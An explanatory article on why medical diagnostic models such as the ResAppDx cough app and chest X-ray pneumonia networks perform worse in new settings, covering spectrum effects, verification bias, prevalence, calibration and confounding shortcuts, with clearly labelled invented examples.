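Overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

sensitivity = Σ (share of cases at severity level s) × (sensitivity at level s)

Suppose a model detects 92% of severe pneumonia and 55% of mild pneumonia. If 80% of the cases are severe, its overall sensitivity is 0.80 × 92% + 0.20 × 55% = 84.6%. If only 20% are severe, the same model's sensitivity is 0.20 × 92% + 0.80 × 55% = 62.4%. The 22.2-point drop equals the change in the share of severe cases (0.60) multiplied by the gap between the two sensitivities (37 points).

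These percentages are invented and were chosen to come close to ResAppDx's 87% and 63%. Neither Porter and colleagues nor Moschovis and colleagues report sensitivity by severity, so nobody outside the company can put the real values into the formula.

Specificity depends on the mix of conditions among non-cases, just as sensitivity depends on the mix of severity among cases. If a model correctly rules out the target disease in 95% of children with asthma and 60% of children with feverish colds, its specificity is 88% when four in five non-cases have asthma and the rest have colds, but 67% when those proportions are reversed. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* makes the same point about real tests.

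In the adult study of ResAppDx, the app correctly gave a negative result to all the people without pneumonia who had no acute cough, but to only 42% of those who had one. If 90% of a clinic's patients without pneumonia had an acute cough, the same rates would give a specificity of 48%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues expect specificity to rise when a test moves from hospital to clinic, because people without the disease are on average further from the diagnostic line in a clinic. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found that most of the influences it examined affect sensitivity more than specificity. ResAppDx's specificity fell by nearly as much as its sensitivity, and the simple account of the spectrum effect does not predict a fall in specificity.

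The likely reason is that pneumonia is not simply the far end of a scale from healthy to ill. A child with bad asthma may be sicker than a child with mild pneumonia, but the wheeze can still make the two easy to tell apart. In Perth, about 70% of the children without pneumonia had some other disease of the lower airways, mostly asthma or bronchiolitis. Moschovis and colleagues do not give the equivalent figure, but the widths of their confidence intervals imply that just under 400 children had lower respiratory disease, about 100 of them with pneumonia. Only about a quarter of the American children without pneumonia therefore had another lower respiratory disease. Most of the rest had a cold or something similar.

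This difference could account for almost all of the fall in specificity. Suppose the app cleared every child with another lower respiratory disease and half of the other children without pneumonia. Its specificity would be 0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 50% = 85% in Perth and 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5% in the United States, almost exactly the published figures. Clearing 100% is extreme, but in Perth the app did clear 97% of the under-twos without pneumonia, most of whom had bronchiolitis. A different definition of pneumonia could also produce these totals, but the mix of children without pneumonia did change a great deal between the two studies.

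A comparison of pneumonia rates alone would not have revealed this, because pneumonia was about equally common in the two ResAppDx studies, at 10.5% in Perth and roughly 8% in the United States. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, advise doctors to use prevalence as a guide when looking for the studies closest to their own situation. They found a significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that specificity falls by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. At that rate, the lower US prevalence should have raised specificity by about one point at most.

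### How hospital admission selects patients

Doctors admit patients because of how ill they are, and the signs that lead to admission are often the ones a test relies on. According to *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, people who go to a clinic or hospital with symptoms tend to have more of the bacteria and inflammation that tuberculosis tests detect. Sensitivity may therefore drop substantially when health workers use the same tests to screen a whole community.

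Recording requirements can also affect which patients are included. In Perth, each child had to produce at least five coughs. Children under two could not cough on request, so Porter and colleagues recorded mainly those who were already coughing because of a lower respiratory disease. Only 19 of the 164 children in this age group had no such disease.

Admission can also make a symptom and a disease appear linked among hospital patients when they are unrelated outside the hospital. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described this in 1946, and epidemiologists now call it Berkson's bias. In the invented example below, 1,000 children have a cough. Of these, 10% have pneumonia and 20% wheeze, and the two are unrelated. Doctors admit 50% of the children with only one of these problems, 75% of those with both, and 5% of those with neither.

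| | All children | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and wheeze | 20 | 15 |
| Pneumonia, no wheeze | 80 | 40 |
| Wheeze, no pneumonia | 180 | 90 |
| Neither | 720 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 181 |

Among all the children, pneumonia is equally common in those who wheeze (20 of 200) and those who don't (80 of 800). Among the admitted children, 14% of those who wheeze have pneumonia, compared with 53% of those who don't. The rates differ on the ward because a child admitted without a wheeze must be there for some other reason, often pneumonia.

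A model trained on inpatients could learn to flag every child who does not wheeze as having pneumonia. On held-out inpatients, this rule would have a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 71%, which looks like a modest success. On all 1,000 children, it would flag 80% of those with pneumonia and 80% of those without it, which is no better than guessing. Testing on more inpatients would not expose the problem, because inpatients who do not wheeze are in fact more likely to have pneumonia than those who do.

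Nobody has shown that ResAppDx used such a rule, but it could have. The symptoms available to the software included wheeze, and none of the 60 Perth children with pneumonia also had an asthma diagnosis, partly because the panel did not diagnose pneumonia when a generalised illness explained the signs. Such a rule would wrongly flag many children with ordinary colds, which would fit the software's low specificity in the United States.

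### Which patients get an X-ray

Doctors do not X-ray every child with a cough, and their choice of whom to X-ray can distort the measured accuracy of a test, a problem called verification bias. Pavlou and colleagues distinguish two forms. In partial verification, only some patients get the reference test. If these are the patients the new test flagged, its sensitivity will look too high, because nobody finds the cases it missed, and its specificity will look too low. In differential verification, patients get different reference tests depending on their result on the new test. Lijmer and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios in studies with differential verification were 2.2 times as high as those in studies that used one reference test for everyone.

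In Perth, how ill a child looked could affect whether the child got an X-ray, but the app's answers could not, because the researchers ran the app only after the panel had made its diagnoses. The panel diagnosed pneumonia if a child had a symptom such as fever or cough together with abnormal sounds from one area of the chest. If the chest sounded normal, the panel needed an X-ray showing a new dense patch. The panel would therefore probably have recorded a child with mild pneumonia, a normal-sounding chest and no X-ray as not having pneumonia.

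An invented example shows the effect on the figures. Of 1,000 children, 200 have pneumonia that only an X-ray can reveal, and half of these cases are severe and half mild. Doctors X-ray 90 of the severe cases and 30 of the mild ones. The model again flags 92% of severe and 55% of mild cases, and it clears 80% of the 800 children without pneumonia. Its true sensitivity is 73.5%. But the researchers know about only the 120 X-rayed cases, and the model flags 99 of these, so they report a sensitivity of 83%. They count the other 80 as children without pneumonia. The model flags 48 of those 80, and because the researchers treat these correct answers as false alarms, they report a specificity of 76% instead of 80%.

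Developers also train the software on these labels. In the example, the training set would mark 70 children with mild pneumonia as not having it, and the software would learn to do the same for similar children. Adding more children labelled the same way would reinforce the error.

Porter and colleagues also left 16 children out of the pneumonia analysis because the panel could not reach a yes or no. This is a small share of the 585 children, but it could matter because only 60 had pneumonia. If all 16 had pneumonia and the app had missed every one, its agreement on positive cases would have been 68% instead of 87%. The real effect is surely smaller, but children whom experts find hard to classify are probably hard for software too.

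### Did hospital-heavy training cause the failure?

The argument that ResAppDx failed in the United States because its developers trained it mostly on hospital patients has four steps:

1. Most of the children in the training set were ill enough to be on a ward.
2. Outpatients' coughs differ from inpatients' coughs, both in children with pneumonia and in children without it.
3. The training set had too few outpatients for the software to learn these differences.
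4. With enough outpatients in the training set, the software would have worked on outpatients.

Most of the training children were probably inpatients. Porter and colleagues report the care setting only for the test set, but they recruited the training children at the same hospitals under the same criteria, so the proportions were probably similar. Being on a ward is only a rough sign of severe pneumonia, because doctors admit some children for being very young or living far away. The researchers also excluded the sickest children, including those on ventilators or high-flow oxygen and those in severe respiratory distress.

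It is not known whether outpatients' coughs sound different. The dipstick study makes it plausible that milder disease is harder to detect, but this does not hold for every test. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) compared 13 tests in patients referred to a specialist and patients not yet referred. All seven symptoms and signs were more sensitive in the unreferred patients, by a median of 15 percentage points. For fits of coughing as a sign of whooping cough, the difference was 30 points. Ultrasound for sinusitis, however, was 22 points less sensitive in the unreferred patients, and a rapid test for streptococcal throat infection performed about the same in both groups. Most of the confidence intervals overlapped, and Vijfschagt and colleagues concluded that there is no universal pattern.

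A cough is a symptom, but a recording of it is a measurement, so these results barely indicate whether ResAppDx's accuracy should have risen or fallen. In the adult study, the app's detection rate hardly varied with severity, but all the patients had come to a hospital.

The claim that the training set had too few outpatients is strongest for children with pneumonia. The set included only 72 of them, and if the same share came from ambulatory care as in the test set, only three or four were outpatients. The claim is weaker for children without pneumonia, because the training set included 121 children with upper respiratory infections and 123 with no disease, whose lungs were probably healthy. These children may have differed from those who visit a clinic, but a simple shortage of examples does not easily explain the 23-point fall in specificity.

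The last step, that more outpatients would have fixed the problem, matters most for deciding what to do next but has the least evidence.

### Missing examples or missing information

Mild pneumonia may change the sound of a cough too little for any model to detect, whatever its training data. A cough mixes sound from the throat, the windpipe and both lungs, so an infection in a small patch of one lung may hardly affect the total.

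Suppose the software reduces each cough to a single number, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 among children with colds. Among children with pneumonia, the curve has the same width, but its average is higher by d. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If severe pneumonia raises the average by 2.5, the AUC is 0.96. If mild pneumonia raises it by 0.5, the AUC is 0.64, close to the 0.63 in the US trial. With a million mild cases, the developers could choose the threshold perfectly, but the AUC would still be 0.64 because the two curves overlap just as much.

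The information could also be in the sound's fine detail, most of which ResAppDx's features leave out. If mild pneumonia shows only in that detail, recruiting more outpatients would not help until the developers used different features.

There is some evidence that outpatients' coughs carry useful information. In the mostly outpatient and emergency US trial, the app identified 76.5% of children who had only upper respiratory disease and correctly excluded it in 70.9% of the others. The corresponding figures in Perth were 79% and 80%, so sensitivity hardly changed. But the parents' answers about fever and wheeze could account for much of this performance, and telling a cold from a chest illness is a different task from finding pneumonia among chest illnesses. The Indian outpatient pilot by Philip and colleagues also did better than chance, but it predicted abnormal X-rays rather than pneumonia.

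To separate the two explanations, researchers could train the software on outpatients and test it on new outpatients. They would recruit every child who comes to a group of clinics with a cough and diagnose them all by the same method. They would then train one version on outpatients and another on inpatients, with the same features and the same number of pneumonia cases, and test both on outpatients from clinics that supplied no training data. Using the same method of diagnosis for every child would be difficult, because guidelines discourage X-rays in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, and Pavlou and colleagues note that giving everyone the same reference test may not be ethical.

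If the outpatient version did much better, the original software had lacked examples. If both versions did badly, the features might lack the necessary information, but the training set might also have been too small. To find out which, the researchers could train on a quarter of the outpatients, then half, then all of them. An AUC that was still rising would justify collecting more data, while one that had levelled off at 0.64 would suggest that the features held no more useful information. The test group would not have to be enormous. With about 100 pneumonia cases, Moschovis and colleagues got an interval for AUC of 0.58 to 0.67, narrow enough to distinguish 0.63 from 0.80.

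ResApp Health may have already done part of this experiment, if it retrained the algorithms on the 2017 US recordings before the 2018 trial, as Abeyratne had proposed. The software would then have failed even after being adapted to American patients, which would favour missing information as the explanation. But Moschovis and colleagues do not report whether the company retrained the algorithms, and the change in the app's inputs does not show that it did, because that change did not require new patients. If the developers trained only on Australian children, the 2018 trial tested how well the Australian model transfers and is not evidence about whether outpatient data would help.

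Even if they did retrain on the 2017 recordings, the poor result would be only weak evidence that the information is missing. Many of those recordings contained other people's coughs or came from children staff had already treated, and the trial had recruited fewer children with pneumonia than the company expected. The 2018 recordings were cleaner, and about half of the children came from outpatient clinics or urgent care. Training on some of these clinics and testing on the rest would be a more direct check, but there were about 100 pneumonia cases across all settings, so there would be few for either.

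## Disease frequency, thresholds and false alarms

The spectrum effect changes a model's sensitivity and specificity. A drop in prevalence can lower PPV, the share of positive results that are correct, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### What a positive result means

Let p be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. A randomly chosen patient has the disease and gets a positive result with probability Se × p. The same patient is free of the disease and gets a positive result anyway with probability (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). PPV is the first of these as a share of the two together:

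PPV = (Se × p) / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

This is Bayes' rule applied to a test, and *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives it in the same form. The table applies it to 2,000 children. The first two columns use ResAppDx's Perth figures for pneumonia, 87% and 85%, and the third uses the 2018 US trial's figures, 63% and 62%.

| | Perth accuracy, 10.5% prevalence | Perth accuracy, 5% prevalence | US accuracy, 5% prevalence |
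|---|---|---|---|
| Children with pneumonia | 210 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 183 | 87 | 63 |
| False alarms | 269 | 285 | 722 |
| PPV | 40% | 23% | 8% |
| Pneumonia among those cleared | 1.8% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

The first column uses the prevalence in the Perth study. Even at that prevalence, most positive results were wrong. There were about 52 correct flags and 76 false alarms, calculated from the percentages that Porter and colleagues report.

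At 5% prevalence and with the US accuracy, a positive result raises the probability of pneumonia from 5% to 8%. That increase gives a doctor little reason to order an X-ray they would not have ordered otherwise. A negative result raises the probability that a child does not have pneumonia only from 95% to 97%.

### The same sums with likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios make this quicker to work out for a single patient. A doctor turns the probability before the test into odds, multiplies by the ratio for the result, and turns the answer back into a probability. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. The positive likelihood ratio was about 5.8 in Perth, which gives odds of 0.31 and a probability of 23%. With the US ratio of 1.65 the odds are 0.087 and the probability is 8%. The 95% interval that Moschovis and colleagues give for that ratio, 1.40 to 1.96, allows a range of only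 7% to 9%, so sampling error does not rescue the result. (Doctors who dislike arithmetic can use a Fagan nomogram, a printed chart described in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, on which a straight line through the starting probability and the likelihood ratio ends at the new probability.)

A positive result is more likely right than wrong only when prevalence is above about 15% using the Perth likelihood ratio, or about 38% using the US one.

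*Diagnostic value of signs, symptoms and diagnostic tests for diagnosing pneumonia* (Schot, Dekker and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the signs that doctors already use in children. In three groups of emergency patients where pneumonia was uncommon, its figures for "looks ill" correspond to positive likelihood ratios of about 1.1, 1.6 and 4.2. Based on the US results, a "yes" from the app is about as informative as a doctor's impression that the child looks ill.

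The app may also lose some information by reporting only "yes" or "no". Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, point out that a single cutoff reduces a disease with many grades of severity to two results. A child just over the threshold and a child far above it get the same "yes", although the second is more likely to have pneumonia.

### Is 5% realistic?

The figure of 5% is close to what studies of family practice have found, though there are few of them. For *Coughing children in family practice and primary care* (2021), Bergmann, Haasenritter and colleagues searched for studies of unselected children who saw a primary-care doctor about a cough. In the three that gave a rate for pneumonia, it was 5.6% of 1,398 children at American and Canadian practices who had been coughing for a month or less, 2.2% of 3,371 episodes of illness in the Netherlands, and 7% of 560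 consultations at one American practice. These rates don't all count the same thing, since a child seen three times for the same illness is one episode but three consultations. Bergmann and colleagues rated none of the three studies as having a low risk of bias overall.

Across that range, the Perth accuracy would give a PPV between 12% and 30%, and the US accuracy between 4% and 11%.

Disease prevalence can vary widely even among patients who are not admitted to hospital. All 17 studies that Schot and colleagues reviewed took place in hospital departments that treat children without admitting them, yet pneumonia rates ranged from 3.4% to 71.7%. The lowest rate came from a study in an Australian emergency department that included any child up to age five with a fever. The highest came from a study in a Polish specialist department that included only children with fever, breathlessness, cough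 and abnormal chest sounds.

The gap is wider for the adult version of the app. In its Australian study, 49% of the patients had pneumonia, and 137 of the 159 positive results were right, a PPV of 86%. If only 5% to 12% of patients had pneumonia, the range Porter and colleagues cite for British primary care, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 25% to 47%.

### Choosing a threshold

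Suppose missing a case of pneumonia does harm M and sending a healthy child for an X-ray does harm H. If a child has pneumonia with probability q, the expected harm is q × M from clearing the child and (1 − q) × H from flagging the child for an X-ray. Flagging is the better choice when q is greater than H / (H + M). If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless X-ray, the doctor should flag every child whose probability of pneumonia is above 10%.

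ResApp's developers instead aimed to balance positive and negative agreement when they chose the adult app's decision threshold and the children's symptom inputs. This gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. But when 5% of children have pneumonia, a point of specificity affects 19 times as many children as a point of sensitivity.

In the bell-curve model from the previous section, suppose the curves for children with and without pneumonia are far enough apart that a balanced threshold gives 86% sensitivity and 86% specificity, close to the Perth results. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is almost exactly right at Perth's prevalence of 10.5% but too low at 5%. The best threshold at 5% prevalence gives 77% sensitivity and 92% specificity. Among 2,000 children, switching to it raises missed cases from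 14 to 23 and cuts false alarms from 266 to 146. With missed cases weighted nine to one, total harm falls by about a tenth.

The harm done by each error also differs between settings. On a ward, an X-ray is close at hand, and nurses will probably notice if a child whom the app cleared gets worse. For a child at home, a false alarm may mean a trip to hospital or an unnecessary course of antibiotics, and if the app misses a case, a parent has to spot it. Both errors could be worse outside the hospital, so it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move. In the bell-curve model, the balanced threshold would suit a clinic with 5% prevalence if a missed case there were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. It would suit the adult study, with its 49% prevalence, if the two errors were about equally bad, which is hard to justify when the disease can kill.

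AUC doesn't measure any of this, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. A model that gives every child with pneumonia a probability of 90% and every other child 70% has a perfect AUC of 1.0, but with a threshold of 50% it flags every child. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, found a real example in a public set of American intensive-care records. A standard score for predicting death in hospital had a noticeably better AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were very inaccurate for African American patients and almost exactly right for white patients. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to generalise from, but it shows that a score can rank patients better in the group for which its probabilities are worse.

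### Calibration and the label-shift correction

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so that of the children given a 30% probability of pneumonia, 30% turn out to have it. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 5% of the children at a clinic have pneumonia, a model that gave every child a probability of 5% would be perfectly calibrated there, but it would not help a doctor distinguish the children who have pneumonia from those who don't.

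A change in prevalence destroys calibration because each prediction has the old prevalence built into it. Bayes' rule in odds form shows where:

P(Y=1 | X) / P(Y=0 | X) = [P(X | Y=1) / P(X | Y=0)] × [p / (1 − p)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio of the patient's findings. Pure label shift changes only the second factor, the prevalence odds. In the 30 medical imaging tasks of *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), calibration error grew as the prevalence moved further from that of the development data, and thresholds tuned on those data did not suit the new setting. AUC stayed the same.

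The remedy follows from the formula. Multiply the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old:

corrected odds = predicted odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

For example, a model calibrated at 10.5% prevalence might give a child a 60% probability of pneumonia in a clinic where the prevalence is 5%. The predicted odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The prevalence odds are 0.053 in the clinic and 0.117 in the calibration data, a ratio of 0.45. The corrected odds are therefore 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.67, which is a probability of 40%.

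The correction can be much larger. Flores and colleagues note that developers often deliberately train medical models on a more even mix of patients with and without a disease than is found where the models are used. If half the patients in the development data had pneumonia, the correction would lower the same child's 60% to 7%.

Once the probabilities are corrected for prevalence, the threshold needs no separate adjustment for it. A clinic that wants to flag children with a probability above 10% can apply that threshold to the corrected probabilities, which is the same as flagging those above 20% on the original ones. ResAppDx shows users only a "yes" or a "no", so the company would have to make the correction inside the software.

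### When severity has changed too

The correction works only if the likelihood ratio is the same in the clinic as in the hospital. The model's 60% for the child above implies that, among hospital patients, a cough like this one is about 13 times as common in children with pneumonia as in children without it. If pneumonia at the clinic is milder and sounds more like a cold, the ratio there might be 3 (an invented figure). The child's probability of pneumonia would then be 14%, and the corrected 40% would still be far too high.

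ResAppDx's results show that correcting for prevalence can make a prediction worse. In Perth, 1.8% of the children whom the app cleared had pneumonia. Correcting this for a clinic with 5% prevalence lowers it to 0.8%. But with the accuracy measured in the US trial, the figure would be 3.0%, which is closer to the uncorrected 1.8%. For positive results, the correction moves the probability in the right direction but not far enough, to 23% instead of 8%.

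Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this kind of adjustment may drastically degrade calibration when the shift is of another type. They propose a check for medical images that needs no new diagnoses. It estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the old cases to match, and then compares the features of the old and new images. If the two sets still differ, something other than prevalence has changed. The outputs alone are not enough, because a change in the images can shift them much as a change in prevalence does. If a clinic had many patients with mild pneumonia, for example, the model would give them lower scores, and pneumonia could wrongly appear rare.

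### Net benefit

A clinic deciding whether to use a model needs to know whether it would do better than a simpler policy, such as X-raying every child with a cough or X-raying none. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and colleagues developed, answers this with a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × c / (1 − c)

Here n is the number of patients and c is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which the doctor would want to act. The factor c / (1 − c) equals H/M in the earlier notation, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed cases. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms offset the benefit of correctly flagging one child. Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero.

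The next table gives net benefit for 2,000 children at 5% prevalence, as a number of children.

| Threshold probability | Flag everyone | App with Perth accuracy | App with US accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61 | 81 | 48 |
| 5% | 0 | 72 | 25 |
| 10% | −111 | 55 | −17 |
| 20% | −375 | 16 | −118 |

With the Perth accuracy, the app does better than flagging everyone or flagging no one at every threshold shown. With the US accuracy, it does better than both only at 5%. Flagging everyone is better at 2%, and flagging no one is better at 10%. A test that answers only "yes" or "no" is useful at thresholds between the probability of disease after a "no" and the probability after a "yes". That range is 0.8% to 23% with the Perth accuracy and 3% to 8% with the US accuracy. The app with the US accuracy is therefore no use to a doctor who would prescribe antibiotics only above 10%, though it might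 be useful to one who wants a low-effort prompt to look again at a child.

These results depend on the prevalence, which a clinic may not know exactly. Flores and colleagues therefore average net benefit over a range of plausible prevalences, spaced evenly in log odds because disease rates can differ tenfold between populations. Their version credits true negatives instead of subtracting false positives, which does not change how models rank at any one prevalence.

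Flagging no one is also a weak comparison, because a clinic without the app still has doctors who decide which children to X-ray. A fair decision curve would include a line for the doctors' unaided judgement. The two studies in children scored the app against panels of specialists who reviewed each case, so their published results do not show whether the app would improve on the treating doctor's decisions.

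## Accidental cues in the data

Correcting a model's output for a new prevalence makes sense only if the output reflects the disease. A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a cue such as the make of the X-ray machine that predicts the label in the dataset but has no stable link to the disease. In the invented example of admitted children, the rule "no wheeze means pneumonia" was a shortcut because it worked on the ward but was useless outside it.

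Shortcuts usually come from confounding. A confounder is a third factor, such as the hospital, that is related to both the model's input and who has the disease. It makes the two correlate even when the disease has no effect on the image or sound.

### How training rewards a shortcut

Training works by reducing the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the recorded diagnoses. For models that output probabilities, developers usually use cross-entropy:

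loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

A model lowers this loss by using any feature that predicts the label, whether that feature is fluid in the chest or a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray film.

Suppose developers pool X-rays from two hospitals. The first supplies 27% of the films, and 34.2% of its films show pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the second. These figures come from the study described next. A model that predicts the overall rate of about 10% for every film has a loss of 0.33. A model that identifies the hospital and predicts that hospital's rate has a loss of 0.22, about a third lower, without using any sign of pneumonia.

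After a random split by patient, the cue predicts the label equally well in the training set and the test set, so learning the cue raises both scores. A held-out test set therefore reveals overfitting but not shortcuts, because a shortcut is a pattern throughout the collection, including the test patients.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had checked whether neural networks for reading X-rays still worked at other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

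The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films and on both together, and always tested on patients who were not in the training set. They also scored a baseline that ignored the image and used the hospital's pneumonia rate as the prediction for each film. The table shows the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on both hospitals pooled | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on Indiana |
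|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.861 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The 0.5s follow from the definition of AUC, since within one hospital every film gets the same score.)

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films. It was no better within either hospital than the network trained on that hospital alone. The high pooled score comes from comparisons between hospitals. At these pneumonia rates, in about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC, the film with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the film without it is from NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can rank nearly all of those pairs correctly.

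In Indiana, the same network scored 0.815, a decent result and higher than the score of either single-hospital network there. The estimate is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, and the confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Still, a hospital in Indiana that had seen only the 0.931 score would have expected a much better model.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system from the film, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. It could do this partly because technicians place a metal token beside the patient to mark left or right, and the token differs between hospitals. Covering the token would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. These other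 differences probably come from how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

Accidental cues can remain even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers had to look through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's files were stored with black and white reversed.

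### Varying the prevalence gap

None of this proves that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital a patient came from, since the hospitals differed in many ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The last column below gives the calculated score for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone under each split.

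| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana | AUC from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the test score of 0.739 accurately predicted the score of 0.732 in Indiana. As the gap between the rates widened, in either direction, the test score rose and became a worse predictor of the Indiana score. At the largest gap, the two scores differed by 0.26.

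The Indiana scores also fell as the gap widened, which suggests that learning the shortcut made the network worse at detecting pneumonia itself. This harm is likely but less certain than the inflation of the internal score, which is well established, because the intervals for the Indiana scores of 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) and 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

The difference between 0.931 and 0.815 in the natural comparison has more than one explanation. Most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients, so the spectrum effect may have contributed. The labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, the software that labeled films from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, which accounts for some of the 34.2%. But these differences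 were the same in all five artificial datasets, so they can't explain why the internal score rose with the gap.

### Cough tests for COVID-19

In the first year of the pandemic, several groups reported that a phone could detect COVID-19 from a cough. *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) reported some of the highest figures, with a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 94.2% and an AUC of 0.97 in people with an official test result. Among people without symptoms, the model detected every infection and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the uninfected. MIT News' *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs* described plans for a free app that people could cough into every day, pending approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

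The coughs came from volunteers around the world who recorded themselves on a website. The researchers took every infected volunteer and an equal number of uninfected ones chosen at random, so the two groups could still differ in country, language or phone. The same team had trained a network to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, with 86% accuracy, and used it as a starting point for part of the COVID-19 model. If infection was more common among speakers of one language, the model could have used language as a shortcut, though this doesn't show that it did.

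Han and colleagues deliberately created biases of this kind. They rebuilt their training data so that most infected people spoke Italian and most uninfected people spoke English. The model then flagged nearly every uninfected Italian speaker as infected and detected only 25% of infected English speakers. The bias strongly affected results on speech but only slightly affected results on coughs, so language is less likely to explain the performance of a model that uses coughs alone. In another version, 85% of the uninfected people were women. That model correctly classified 93% of uninfected women but detected just 23% of infected women, because it had largely learned to treat a female voice as a sign of health.

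By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that COVID-19 could be detected from sound, according to *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024). Of these, 44 reported an AUC or similar score above 0.90.

### The UK study

Coppock and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale for the UK government. Between March 2021 and March 2022 they collected recordings from 67,842 adults with a laboratory (PCR) test result, 23,514 positive and 44,328 negative. Each volunteer read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, and coughed once and then three times in a row. When the data were split randomly into training and test sets, the best model, which used the spoken sentence, had an AUC of 0.846.

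The volunteers had come by two routes. Some had taken a test through the national Test-and-Trace service, which most people used because they had symptoms. Others belonged to REACT, a survey that tested random samples of people from the National Health Service's patient register whether or not they felt ill. As a result, nearly everyone with COVID-19 in the study had symptoms, and most people without it had none:

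| | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Any symptom | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| No symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% |

Asking each person "Do you have any symptoms?" would have identified 96% of the infected and cleared 73% of the uninfected, for an AUC of 0.85, the same as the audio model's. Coppock and colleagues assumed that in the general population 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, which would lower the question's AUC to 0.73. Recruitment had strengthened the link between symptoms and infection, much as hospital admission created a link between wheeze and pneumonia in the Berkson example.

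The researchers built a matched test set to find out what the sound added. They sorted people into groups that had the same recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six health questions, including whether they had a cough, a sore throat or any symptom at all. Within each group, they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people by randomly removing the surplus from whichever side was larger. None of the matched characteristics could then predict infection. In the matched set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, the AUC was 0.619 (95% interval 0.594 to 0.644).

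The fall from 0.846 to 0.619 slightly overstates the effect of matching, because the two scores come from models trained on different data. The model that scored 0.619 on matched people scored 0.800 on an ordinary test set. Training on matched people as well raised the matched score only to 0.635.

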